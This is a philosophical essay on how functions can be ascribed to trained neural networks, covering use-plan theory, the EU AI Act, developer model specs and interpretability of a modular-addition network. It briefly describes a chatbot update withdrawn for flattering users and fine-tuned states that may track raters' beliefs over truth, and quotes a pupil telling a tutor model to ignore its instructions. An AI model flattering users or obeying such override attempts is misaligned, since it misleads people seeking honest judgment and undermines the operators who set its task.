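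Some objects are borderline artifacts, but trained networks are nowhere near the middle of any of these scales. People train them deliberately, whereas feet wear a path by accident. A trained network is also not a slightly modified original, like the shell, because training changes every weight it adjusts. And a network had no purposes of its own before people gave it theirs. A person could therefore accept everything Sperber says about grapes and still consider a trained network about as artificial as any object.

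A network is unusual on one scale that the standard definition leaves out, the share of the working structure that somebody chose for a reason. A hand-built clock ranks near the top because its maker can defend each wheel. A sword ranks a good deal lower, since the smith chose the length and balance but not the crystal structure of the steel. A network ranks lower still. Its makers can defend the architecture and the selection of data, often by citing experiments, but not any particular weight. Thompson's chip ranks about as low, and a dog is probably near the bottom.

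## Stating the function of the whole system

A company can usually say what a network is for before training it, while the weights are still random numbers. It may intend the network to find tumors, for example. But that intention doesn't make the network able to find them, and a network that can find them may still be useless to a hospital. Philosophers who tie functions to human intentions therefore have to explain what else a function requires.

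### Use plans and the ICE conditions

Houkes and Vermaas start from use plans, the series of actions by which people reach their goals. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, uses driving a car as an example. A driver can fasten the seat belt and check the fuel in either order, but has to press the clutch before changing gear. The goal determines which steps are needed, so someone who only wants to listen to the radio in the garage doesn't need to release the hand brake.

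Using an object means carrying out a plan for it, and designing means working out such a plan and communicating it. In Vermaas and Houkes (2003), *Developing Plans of Use*, designers start with users' goals and then work out actions that would achieve them. They describe a new object only if the plan calls for one that doesn't exist yet. One plan can cover several objects, as the plan for driving a car also covers its door, its hand brake and perhaps its spark plugs. Most trained networks are like the spark plugs, because people use a product that contains the network.

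The ICE theory concerns when someone may ascribe a function to an object. The letters stand for the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function, from which Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *The ICE-function theory*, took elements. In plain words, a person justifiably ascribes a function to an object, relative to a use plan, if:

1. the person believes that the object has the capacity in question;
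2. the person believes that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity;
3. the person can justify both beliefs;
4. the person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with word that its designer holds them.

The plan that designers communicate to users distinguishes an object's function from everything else it does. A car carries people and also makes noise, but the noise plays no useful part in any plan its designers communicate to drivers.

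Vaccari (2013), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, objects that a theory of this kind is about people's beliefs and leaves open what artifacts are in themselves. That description is fair, but the focus on belief makes the theory suitable for someone deciding whether to rely on a network. That person needs to know what they are entitled to believe about the network, although a belief that meets all the theory's conditions may still be wrong.

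### A network that flags tumors

Suppose a company trains a network on breast scans. The network gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and ordinary software flags any scan that scores above a threshold. Under the company's use plan, a radiologist reads every scan as usual and then looks again at the flagged ones.

The belief about the capacity is that scans with tumors tend to get higher scores than scans without them. The belief about the plan is that radiologists will find more tumors because of the flags. The company could be right about the capacity and wrong about the plan if, for example, the network flags only large, obvious tumors that radiologists would have found anyway.

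To justify the belief about the capacity, the company runs the network on 10,000 stored scans from patients whose later history it knows. A hundred of them had a tumor. The network flags 90 of those hundred and 5 percent of the other 9,900 scans, which is 495. About 15 percent of the 585 flags are correct.

These figures support the company's plan, in which a wrong flag leads a radiologist to take a second look. They would not support a plan in which a surgeon operates on everyone the network flags, because about 85 percent of those patients have no tumor. The company may therefore say that the network's function is to pick out scans for a second look, but not that its function is to diagnose cancer, even though the weights would be the same under either plan.

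A test on stored scans gives little evidence about whether the flags help radiologists. To find out, the company has to let radiologists work with and without the flags and count the tumors they find. If the radiologists find more with the flags, the company has evidence for both beliefs. The company meets the communication condition by writing instructions and training the staff, and a radiologist who takes the training meets it by receiving the plan.

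A person could run both tests and write the instructions without ever looking at the network's weights or knowing how it distinguishes a tumor from healthy tissue.

Houkes and Vermaas's theory lets us ascribe a function to the whole network even though nobody can explain how its weights produce its scores. They do require a theory of functions to make explicit how an artifact's function relates to its physical characteristics, but theirs connects the two by requiring a justified belief that the object has the capacity. People can have good evidence of a capacity long before they can explain it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors in 1950 were surely justified in calling it a painkiller, although John Vane didn't work out how it reduces pain until 1971.

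The weakness of evidence from tests is that it covers only cases like the ones tested. Suppose the hospital had sent patients with suspicious lumps to a newer scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A network that detected only the mark would score well on the stored scans. The company would then falsely believe that the network detects tumors, and that belief might even be justified if the company had no reason to suspect the mark. Testing the network on scans from a hospital with different machines would expose the mistake. That test doesn't require looking inside the network either, but somebody has to think of it.

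People rely less on the designer's word about an ordinary product as they gain experience with it. Houkes notes that the buyer of a new car trusts it because somebody designed it for driving, whereas the owner of a five-year-old car would cite their own experience. The designers of a trained network rely on experience from the start because they can't derive the network's accuracy from a drawing, so their word is roughly as reliable as their tests.

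Retraining interrupts this accumulation of experience. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats retraining as part of the nature of AI systems and asks when a retrained system is still the same system. Ferrario sorts systems by the technical capability they are designed for, such as predicting credit risk. Two systems of one kind count as the same if they perform the same function, have the same trustworthiness criteria and meet those criteria to a compatible degree. By this standard, a hospital has to test a retrained tumor network again before treating it as the same one it has used for two years.

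### When the plan is open-ended

Ferrario's way of sorting systems requires stating a system's capability, which is hard to do for a general-purpose chatbot. "Predicts the next token" is exact and describes what pretraining rewards, but hardly anyone who asks for a cover letter has a plan that involves tokens. "Helps with whatever the user wants" covers the cover letter and every other use, but no test could establish that a chatbot does this.

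Houkes and Vermaas noticed a milder version of the problem in cell phones. They remark that, on a plan-based view, devices with ever more functions would be many things at once. Such a device belongs to many definite use plans, or doesn't clearly belong to any, and people use it in very open-ended circumstances. They consider this a curious consequence of the view, not a refutation. Phones also acquired uses their makers hadn't set out to provide. Vaccari points out that text messaging was originally a side feature.

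A phone's camera and alarm clock are separate programs with separate buttons, which keeps its uses somewhat apart. A chatbot has one text box for both translating a menu and giving advice about a divorce, so the point where one use plan stops and another starts cannot be identified from the object itself.

The ICE conditions work best when applied to one plan at a time. Suppose a tourist uses a chatbot to translate menus. The company advertises translation, a friend has recommended the chatbot, and the dishes that arrive match its descriptions. The tourist is justified in calling it a menu translator. Now suppose the tourist asks it whether two medicines are safe to take together. Correct menu translations are very poor evidence that it can judge drug interactions, so the tourist lacks justification for this use unless they know of tests on medical questions. The chatbot might well answer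 correctly, but that would only show something it can do, not a function this tourist is entitled to ascribe to it.

The communication condition is also met less often here. People often make up a plan while typing, use it once and tell nobody. Houkes treats designing for oneself alone as a borderline case. Such cases are rare with toothbrushes but must be very common with chatbots.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see a serious danger in such open-endedness and argue against trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything yet seen. Engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles, because the application determines what they need to check. Without a defined application, nobody can properly test whether a system is safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work instead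 on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise calls for researchers to be more specific about their engineering goals.

The argument is about AGI, and it only partly carries over to the chatbots people use today. A general-purpose system can still be testable. The maker of a computer processor doesn't know which programs customers will run, but every program consists of instructions from a fixed list, and the maker can check each instruction against a written definition. A chatbot has no such list, and nobody can break down "advise me about my divorce" into basic operations that someone has already tested, so good results on a thousand tasks leave some doubt about the next one.

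Gebru and Torres are therefore right about claims that cover every use, such as "this chatbot is safe". Their argument is much weaker against a narrow claim. For example, a town council can give the chatbot a defined task, which its developer never did, such as drafting replies to complaints about parking. It can then test the chatbot on last year's complaints and ask its staff to mark the replies.

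### Documents that supply part of the plan

Lawmakers in the European Union faced the same problem when they wrote the AI Act. How strictly the Act regulates a system depends largely on its "intended purpose". The text adopted in 2024 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

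This is very close to a communicated use plan. Designers' intentions change while they work, and Houkes gives the example of Spencer Silver, who was looking for a strong glue and produced a very weak one, which another designer later found ideal for removable notes. Houkes counts only the plans that designers communicate, because users can't do anything with the others. The same restriction applies here, so a company that privately means its tumor network for second looks but advertises it as a way to diagnose cancer can't easily appeal to what it had in mind.

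The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" quite differently, as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how its maker puts it on the market, and can be built into a variety of other systems. In ICE terms, this definition includes the model's capacities but no plan, since it doesn't mention what anyone intends the model for.

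The text has since changed, but not in this respect. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 as targeted changes that extend deadlines for high-risk systems, add prohibited practices and clarify the Act's scope. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, still describes a law that regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

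The purpose becomes relevant again when somebody builds something with the model. A company may give a general-purpose system a high-risk task, such as sorting job applications. Under the Act, that company has the duties of a provider, even though it did not train the model. This is sensible because it is the first company in the chain that could say what the system should do and test whether it does.

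Developers have also published their own documents. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave and ranks the instructions they may receive, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from the user. In one example, a business has set up the model as a math tutor that gives hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints.

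A use plan consists of the user's actions, but the Model Spec is mostly about the model's actions, so it isn't a use plan. It is more like a taxi company's rulebook, which covers how drivers should treat any passenger but leaves the destination to the passenger. OpenAI similarly leaves businesses and users to choose the model's task, as a business does in the math tutor example.

The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is even less like a set of instructions for use. Anthropic explains its reasons at length and mostly prefers cultivating good judgment to laying down rules. The document includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic compares it to a trellis, which supports a plant while leaving it room to grow.

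Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, which makes it an unusual design document. It describes what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and helps shape the weights that determine what Claude is like, whereas the booklet that comes with a coffee maker has no effect on the coffee maker. The constitution is therefore partly a means of producing the network and partly a statement of what the network is for.

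Both companies' documents set definite standards that testers can check, and a model can fail to meet them much as a bridge can fail to meet a building code. But the standards mostly concern conduct that should be the same in every use. Neither document specifies how accurately the model should check a tax return, so an accountant who wants to know has to find or run a separate test. The two companies have therefore answered only part of Gebru and Torres's complaint.

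### Whether designers' intentions matter

Several philosophers think the ICE theory is wrong to give designers a large role. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the idea that an artifact's function depends on its maker's intentions "fatally flawed". Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes the simplest form of this idea, on which an artifact is whatever its original author intended it to be. Houkes and Vermaas let an object acquire new functions along with new plans, so they don't hold this simple view, but they still require somebody to have had a plan.

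*A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2012), by Beth Preston, explains function by how people use and keep reproducing things, rather than by what designers intended. A standard example is beer, which gardeners put out to keep slugs off their vegetables. Gardeners discovered this use and told each other about it, without any involvement from brewers. Barry Allen's review of the book highlights another of its themes, that almost any use of an artifact is to some degree collaborative. A lone designer with a finished idea is therefore a poor model for how things acquire functions.

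Houkes replies that the gardeners were designers, because designing requires only working out a plan and communicating it. Designer is a role that a brewer, an engineer or a gardener can fill. The reply fits chatbots well. When someone finds a wording that gets a chatbot to turn meeting notes into a list of tasks, and posts it online, the post is a plan, a series of actions that others can follow to reach a goal. But the reply also makes the theory easier to defend than it should be. If anyone who gives an object a new function automatically counts as a designer, designers will always be responsible for new functions.

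The two views differ when something spreads without anyone planning it. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* quotes a definition of proper function by Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson that relies on the market. Under this definition, a thing has a proper function if things of its kind exist now because earlier ones met a need or want in the marketplace by performing that function, which led people to make and distribute more of them.

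Parsons and Carlson's definition and the ICE theory can disagree about flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it praised users and agreed with them far too much. Suppose the company had kept the update, people had come back for the praise, and OpenAI had made its later models flattering for that reason. Flattery would then be a proper function of those models on Parsons and Carlson's definition, but not on the ICE theory, unless somebody had communicated a plan for using them that works by means of flattery. Flattery would prevent other plans from working, such as asking a model for an honest opinion of a business idea.

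The market definition explains why the models keep flattering people, while the ICE theory explains why the person with the business idea has grounds for complaint. The second explanation is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot.

The ICE theory also handles new products better. The first tumor network of its kind has no ancestors that succeeded in the marketplace, so a theory based on reproduction has trouble giving it a function on its first day in a hospital, when the hospital needs to know what the network is for. Houkes and Vermaas require a theory to allow for radically new functions. They note that Preston responded to their list of requirements by suggesting that one might give some of them up, but I would be reluctant to give up this requirement.

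Designers may also have no special authority over what an artifact is good for. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, describes the philosopher Maarten Franssen's account, in which calling something a good drill means saying that it works properly and that anyone with holes to drill therefore has a reason to use it. That reason comes from the person's needs and what the drill can do, and it doesn't seem to matter who designed the drill.

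Houkes concedes much of this. Professional designers' plans have social and legal privileges, which is why a manufacturer can refuse a refund for "improper" use. But a plan is rational if it is effective and efficient, whoever thought of it, and improper use can work very well.

Designers of general-purpose networks have even less claim to know best. A lawyer who has checked a chatbot's summaries of 200 old contracts knows more about its value for that work than the people who trained it. Developers are still privileged in one way, because only they can change the network. Houkes describes a driver who trades in her car for one that differs only in having a catalytic converter, and who keeps filling it with leaded fuel. If the dealer told her to switch to unleaded, the poor performance is her fault, but if she had no way of knowing, nobody can blame her. By the same reasoning, a developer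 that replaces the model behind a chatbot should tell the lawyer, because she checked the old model's summaries.

### What people want besides the function

Vaesen instead criticizes the dual-nature program for paying too much attention to function. Many features of an artifact reflect people's intentions but have little to do with what it is for. Microsoft Word and OpenOffice Writer both produce documents, but Word's source code is secret and Writer's is public, for reasons that have nothing to do with producing documents. In 1986 a British company replaced its 1983 shop scale with one that weighed things just as the old one had, but with four main components instead of eight, so that it would be easier to manufacture. By one estimate, Microsoft released Windows 95 with more than 13,000 defects that it had decided to fix later, because being first on the market was profitable.

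Trained networks have many such features. One of two equally accurate tumor networks may run on the hospital's own computers, while the other sends every scan to the company that made it. Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data because it favors open research, but the model would write the same sentences if the data were secret. The companies' documents also state such aims. In a 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and Anthropic writes in the constitution that Claude is central to its commercial success.

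Vaesen presents this as an addition to the dual-nature thesis, not a refutation, and that seems right. It doesn't affect the ICE conditions, but it means that a network can have a well-supported function and still be a bad thing to use. One of Vaesen's examples is the Tricho System, a device from the 1920s that removed unwanted hair by exposing the face to x-rays for four minutes at a time, often weekly for months. It worked, but it also caused skin damage and cancer, and American regulators banned it in the 1940s.

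Vaesen advises against building safety into the function, for example by saying that a razor's function is to remove hair without causing cancer. The list of such conditions would never end, since a razor also shouldn't electrocute its user or be as loud as an airplane, and a description that included them all would be useless. This helps explain why the Model Spec and the constitution read so little like statements of function. Much of their text is about what a model should not do, whatever its job.

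The designers of a razor, however, can leave most of the list unwritten, because they chose each part and know that none could make the noise of an airplane. The developers of a chatbot didn't choose the contents of its weights, so they can't rule out an unwanted behavior by going through the parts. They have to think of the behavior in advance, or learn of it from users, and then test for it.

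## Finding the functions of the parts inside

The company that trained the tumor network can say that the whole network is for picking out scans for a second look, but it can't say what a particular group of weights is for. The engineers who put a spark plug in a car, by contrast, believed that it would ignite the fuel and could justify that belief. The ICE theory bases functions on justified beliefs of this kind, so under it the spark plug has a function but the weights do not, at least until somebody studies them.

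Yet researchers often describe what parts of a network do, saying for example that one neuron responds to curves or that a certain circuit copies a word from earlier in the text. (A neuron is one of the sums inside a layer, after the layer's fixed function has been applied to it. A circuit is a group of neurons and the weights that connect them.) If the parts really have these functions, the functions must come from something other than a designer's beliefs. Biologists have the same problem with the heart, which nobody designed. Some philosophers answer that a part's function depends on what it contributes to the system now, and others that it depends on why the part is there.

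### What a part contributes

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps explain how the body gets oxygen to its tissues, and how the heart came about doesn't matter. Philosophers call this a causal-role function. The idea suits trained networks well because anyone with the weights can examine what a part does, even though nobody chose its function.

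*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) takes a closely related approach. During training, a network's parts take on specialized roles that its designers often didn't anticipate. Researchers look for these roles by breaking the network's behavior down into simpler operations and matching each operation to a part. In Rabiza's example, Cammarata and colleagues analyzed a circuit that detects curves in an image-recognition network at OpenAI. They also set out to build the same algorithm by hand in a new network, which would work only if their explanation had left out little.

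Engineers already describe components this way. Vermaas concluded in 2006 that they can ascribe a function to a component from the artifact's physical structure alone, but that to ascribe one to the whole artifact they must consider what people want to achieve with it and how they use it. A mechanic who finds an unfamiliar engine in a barn can tell that the spark plug ignites the fuel, but whether the engine was for pumping water or sawing wood depends on how the farmer used it. Houkes and Vermaas's chapter *Engineering, science and biology* (2010) accordingly allows functional roles based on physical analysis without a use plan, though it treats functions relative to a plan as the central ones in technology. So even in their theory, a part can have a role that no designer thought of.

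A common objection to the causal-role account is that it counts too many effects as functions. The heart's thumping helps doctors diagnose patients, so making that sound would be one of the heart's functions. Similarly, running a network warms the computer, so every multiplication in the network would have the function of heating the office, relative to the building's capacity to stay warm.

Cummins could accept this example with little change to his account. A causal-role function is always relative to a capacity that somebody wants to explain, and he thought the explanation was worth giving only to the extent that the parts do something simpler than the whole and their organization helps explain the result. Heating the office doesn't meet this standard. Each multiplication gives off a little heat, the heat adds up, and a network of random weights would warm the office equally well. In contrast,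 a network that can add loses that capacity if someone shuffles its weights.

The reply still doesn't establish what a part is supposed to do. The philosopher Justin Garson follows Karen Neander in separating a "minimal" sense of function from a "proper" one. In the minimal sense, a kneecap's function is an activity that its structure permits, such as extending the knee. A crushed kneecap no longer permits this, but in this sense it has only changed, not malfunctioned. The proper sense distinguishes what a part is for from its side effects and allows for malfunction. Causal-role functions are closer to the minimal kind.

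Researchers can also mistake a correlation for a contribution. Some neurons in image networks are active mainly for one class of picture, such as dogs, and once seemed a promising way to interpret a network. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how training produces the structures they find, describes this selectivity as a side effect of training. A neuron may be active whenever a picture contains a dog even if the network doesn't need that neuron to recognize dogs. To test whether the network needs a part, researchers use ablation, which means switching the part off to see what changes.

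### A network that adds on a clock

One of the most complete analyses of this kind is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. For example, 100 + 30 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

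The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this late, abrupt improvement "grokking".

A programmer would solve the problem by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum was too large. Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses trigonometry instead:

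1. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. If one hour is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19, then 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 30 is at 95.6 degrees.
2. It combines the sines and cosines using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the summed angle, which is 414.2 degrees here. That is the same direction as 54.2 degrees.
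3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and that answer's own angle. The score is highest, at 1, when the difference is zero. The angle for 17 is 54.2 degrees, so 17 wins.

With only one circle, neighboring answers would be hard to separate. The angle for 18 is only 3.19 degrees further on, so 18 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network does the same addition on several circles at once, each turning at a different frequency. This network mainly used five, on which one hour moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far as on the plain clock. The right answer scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 5. If all five count equally, 18 scores 0.71 on the first circle and below zero on the other four, for a total of about −2.

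The team tested this claim about what the parts contribute in several ways. A simple formula with a single frequency could largely reproduce the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer. Replacing the activity of all 433 with the formulas had no effect on accuracy.

The ablations gave more direct evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70 percent, though the error was already so small that this could have changed hardly any answers. The team also found ten patterns of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that the output seemed to rely on. Keeping only these patterns halved the error. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the error of about 4.7 from assigning equal probability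 to all 113 answers.

It is therefore reasonable to say that the function of the 44 neurons tied to frequency 14 is to compute that frequency's share of the sum, although nobody intended them to. The same analysis also shows that the network's first step encodes the numbers at six frequencies, but the later steps make significant use of only five. The sixth is as regular as the others but has little or no function, because it contributes almost nothing to the addition.

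These functions depend on which capacity the researchers set out to explain. They knew from the start that the network was for addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) chose the same task because researchers have a good idea of what a solution should look like. It found the Fourier method in a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, and changed the weights to confirm that accuracy depended on the frequencies. A chatbot has no comparable single task. A circuit inside it might help translate a menu and also help flatter the user, and a researcher who studies only one of these capacities would find only part of what the circuit does.

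### The same task with different parts

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that networks built much like this one often add in a different way. They call the method of adding angles the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. According to the summary in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), both methods place the numbers on circles. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines to get the summed angle, whereas the Pizza adds the two positions as if they were arrows from the center.

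Adding arrows works because the sum of two equally long arrows points halfway between them. For 100 and 30 on the plain clock, the sum points to 27.1 degrees, and doubling that gives 54.2, the angle of 17. The Pizza works poorly when two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, because they almost cancel out and that circle gives very little information about the pair. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and this weakness may be part of the reason.

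The method a network learns depends on its width and on the strength of its attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Small changes in these settings can abruptly switch the result from one method to the other, and some networks contain both. Two networks built for the same task can therefore give the same answers even though their parts have different functions, so knowing what a network is for is not enough to work out what its parts do.

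Later work has looked for what these networks have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that they share a single algorithm at a more abstract level. This doesn't have to conflict with Zhong and colleagues' result, since networks can share an abstract algorithm but carry it out in different steps. A more abstract description would give the parts the same functions in more networks, but it would be less useful for deciding which weights to change.

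*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), an earlier attempt at a universal account, replicated the result for 113 and extended the explanation to other operations, including rearrangements of a list. Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Researchers can be wrong about causal-role functions, as this earlier account was, even though those functions don't depend on anyone's intention.

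### What a part was selected for

The ablations show how the network adds, but they don't explain why it contains those five frequencies. Selected-effects theories of function address this kind of "why" by defining a part's function as the past effect for which selection favored it. Garson's example is the zebra's stripes, whose function, according to the leading theory, is to deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring because their stripes kept flies away, which helps explain why zebras have stripes today. A particular zebra's stripes still have that function even if they fail to deter any flies, because the function depends on history rather than on whether the stripes can perform it now.

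The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that supporters of these theories usually allow functions to arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process". Training might be such a process, but the parts of a network don't have offspring. Garson extends the theory from reproduction to retention, arguing that a part can get a function by outlasting others because of what it does. Cells in the brain, for example, don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Similarly, an infant who discovers that a piercing cry brings its father will keep using that cry and drop the others.

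Critics objected that Garson's theory would give functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they wear away more slowly, but resisting the waves isn't the function of a rock's hardness, and a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Garson answered that selection happens in a population, whose members affect one another's chances, and that rocks scattered on a beach don't do this. The critics then proposed rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, or that grind together in a tumbler. In the latest version of Garson's theory, the members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's chances through their use of common resources. Animals that drink from the same pool meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler do not.

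### Whether gradient descent selects

To apply this theory to training, we have to specify what varies, what training retains, and whether there is a population. The answers depend on what we assume undergoes selection.

| Candidate | What varies | What lasts | Is this selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole networks from several training runs | Settings, data or starting weights | The network that the team keeps | Yes, if they compete for the team's choice |
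| Possible next steps in training | Direction and size | The effect of the step taken | No, because the other steps never happen |
| Single weights | Their values | Every weight, with a new value | No, because none outlasts another |
| Mechanisms inside one network | Strength and usefulness | Those that training keeps up | Debatable |

Choosing among whole networks is selection in a fairly ordinary sense, but it rarely explains much about their parts. If a team keeps the best of five networks, that choice gives a circuit in it a function only if the circuit helped the network outperform the other four.

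The row on possible steps comes from an exchange among readers of the forum post *optimisation selective versus predictive*. One objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no rejection and no competition. Another answers that it could count as selecting among all possible small steps, which "compete" on how much they would reduce the error. The objection seems stronger. When gradient descent raises a weight from 0.5 to 1.3, it doesn't also create a network with a lower weight and discard it. It calculates one result directly, and if that counts as selection, so does solving an equation.

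*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation in the random starting weights instead. On this view, gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others, much as natural selection refines traits. This is more plausible, because the patterns are present from the start, if only faintly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes how Fourier features emerge from random starting weights. Its subtitle includes "Lottery Ticket", a term researchers use for a part of an untrained network that happens to start out well placed for the task.

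Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection does not need a population. It requires only that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that each state is about as persistent as the ones just before it, so that improvements can build up. His main example is a lock with 23 letter wheels that opens on one phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until the whole phrase appeared would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, a single lock reaches the phrase in about ten minutes.

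Arthur counts neural networks among his examples, but gradient descent fits his first condition badly because it calculates which way to change each weight. Large models usually train on a different batch of data at each update, which adds some randomness, but Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs every time. After they had randomly chosen the pairs and the starting weights, the addition network developed without any further randomness.

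The best case for selection comes from the late stages of that network's training. Nanda and colleagues divide its development into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training pairs. The Fourier mechanism formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the error on new pairs barely changed. In the cleanup phase, from 9,400 to about 14,000, the memorizing components disappeared and the network began to get new pairs right. The abrupt improvement therefore came after the better mechanism had formed, and *A Toy Model of Universality* attributes the delay to interference from the memorized answers.

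Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, caused the cleanup. A weight keeps its size only if gradient descent keeps pushing it back up, which happens only while a larger weight would reduce the error. Both mechanisms gave the right answers for the training pairs, but the Fourier mechanism did so with smaller weights, so weight decay favored it. When the team trained networks without weight decay or a similar pressure, the late improvement did not occur.

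This looks a lot like selection. Two mechanisms existed side by side, and one outlasted the other because of what it did and how large its weights had to be. They also shared something like a resource, because gradient descent pushes on weights only while error remains. Once the Fourier mechanism fit the training pairs, little kept the memorizing weights from shrinking.

But Garson requires the members of a population to be of the same type, and a store of memorized sums is hardly the same type of thing as a method for adding angles. The frequencies are better candidates, since there were 56 possible ones and the network ended up relying on five. However, a frequency is a pattern across many weights, and the researcher chooses to describe the weights that way. This is awkward for Garson, who wants populations to exist regardless of what anyone thinks about them, although the description can't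 be arbitrary if five frequencies account for nearly everything the network does. "Selection" is a fair word for the cleanup phase, in which training removed something that already existed. It fits the formation of the Fourier mechanism less well, because training was mostly building something new.

A part may also get its function from whatever produced it, in which case it doesn't need its own history of selection. Ruth Millikan, who helped develop the selected-effects theory, distinguishes direct functions, which come from a thing's own history of selection, from derived functions. A thing has a derived function if whatever produced it did so as a means of performing its own function. For example, if a process in the brain has the function of producing useful connections between cells, each new connection can get a function from that process without having outlasted any rivals. Brandon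 Conley, a critic of Garson, uses this distinction to defend the traditional theory. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* also discusses the dispute over whether Millikan's theory can cover such cases without Garson's extension.

The same reasoning can apply to training programs, which people keep and copy because earlier versions produced networks with low error. A mechanism that a program produces by reducing error would then have the derived function of helping to reduce it, whether or not training counts as selection. This is probably the safest way for a selected-effects theorist to give functions to a network's parts, but the functions are very general. The 44 neurons for frequency 14 and the 433 neurons as a group would all be there to reduce error, and we would still need the ablations to find out how each does so.

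### Functions that let a network be wrong about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use selected effects to argue that a language model's internal states can be about things in the world, even if the model has only processed text. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for this: a state must carry information about something, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. This history makes error possible, because a state with the function of tracking something can fail to track it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no such history, so it can't misrepresent fire.

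Their clearest case is fine-tuning for factual accuracy. If a model gets higher rewards for true answers, the internal states that help it produce those answers persist through training because of the information they carry. Their claims about pretraining are more tentative. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty or belongs to one player or the other, and these states affect the moves it predicts.

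The argument works only if training is the right kind of history. In one version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that it is less clear whether models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but that learning alone may be enough according to some prominent theories. If learning is enough, the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on whether there is a population of mechanisms.

A harder problem is working out what the states were selected for. In much fine-tuning, people rank the model's answers, and the reward depends on which answers they accept. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would do as well as one that tracked the facts whenever the raters were right, and better whenever they were wrong. The training history may therefore support the function "tracks what raters believe" at least as well as "tracks the truth". Rewards based on checking a mathematical answer or running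 code don't have this particular weakness.

In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may not match human concepts at all. The researchers who studied the addition network were lucky that its mechanism turned out to be in any trigonometry textbook. A reader of the post objects that engineers also tune ordinary feedback controllers until they work, so a controller's states would get functions in the same way. This seems harmless, since few people deny that the parts of an oven's temperature control have functions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say in the post that a system can have states with content without having a mind.

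### Identical weights, one set compiled and one trained

A transformer can also get its weights without training. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. It is meant to give interpretability researchers networks whose workings are already known, which they have lacked, so that they can test their methods. Its developers think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

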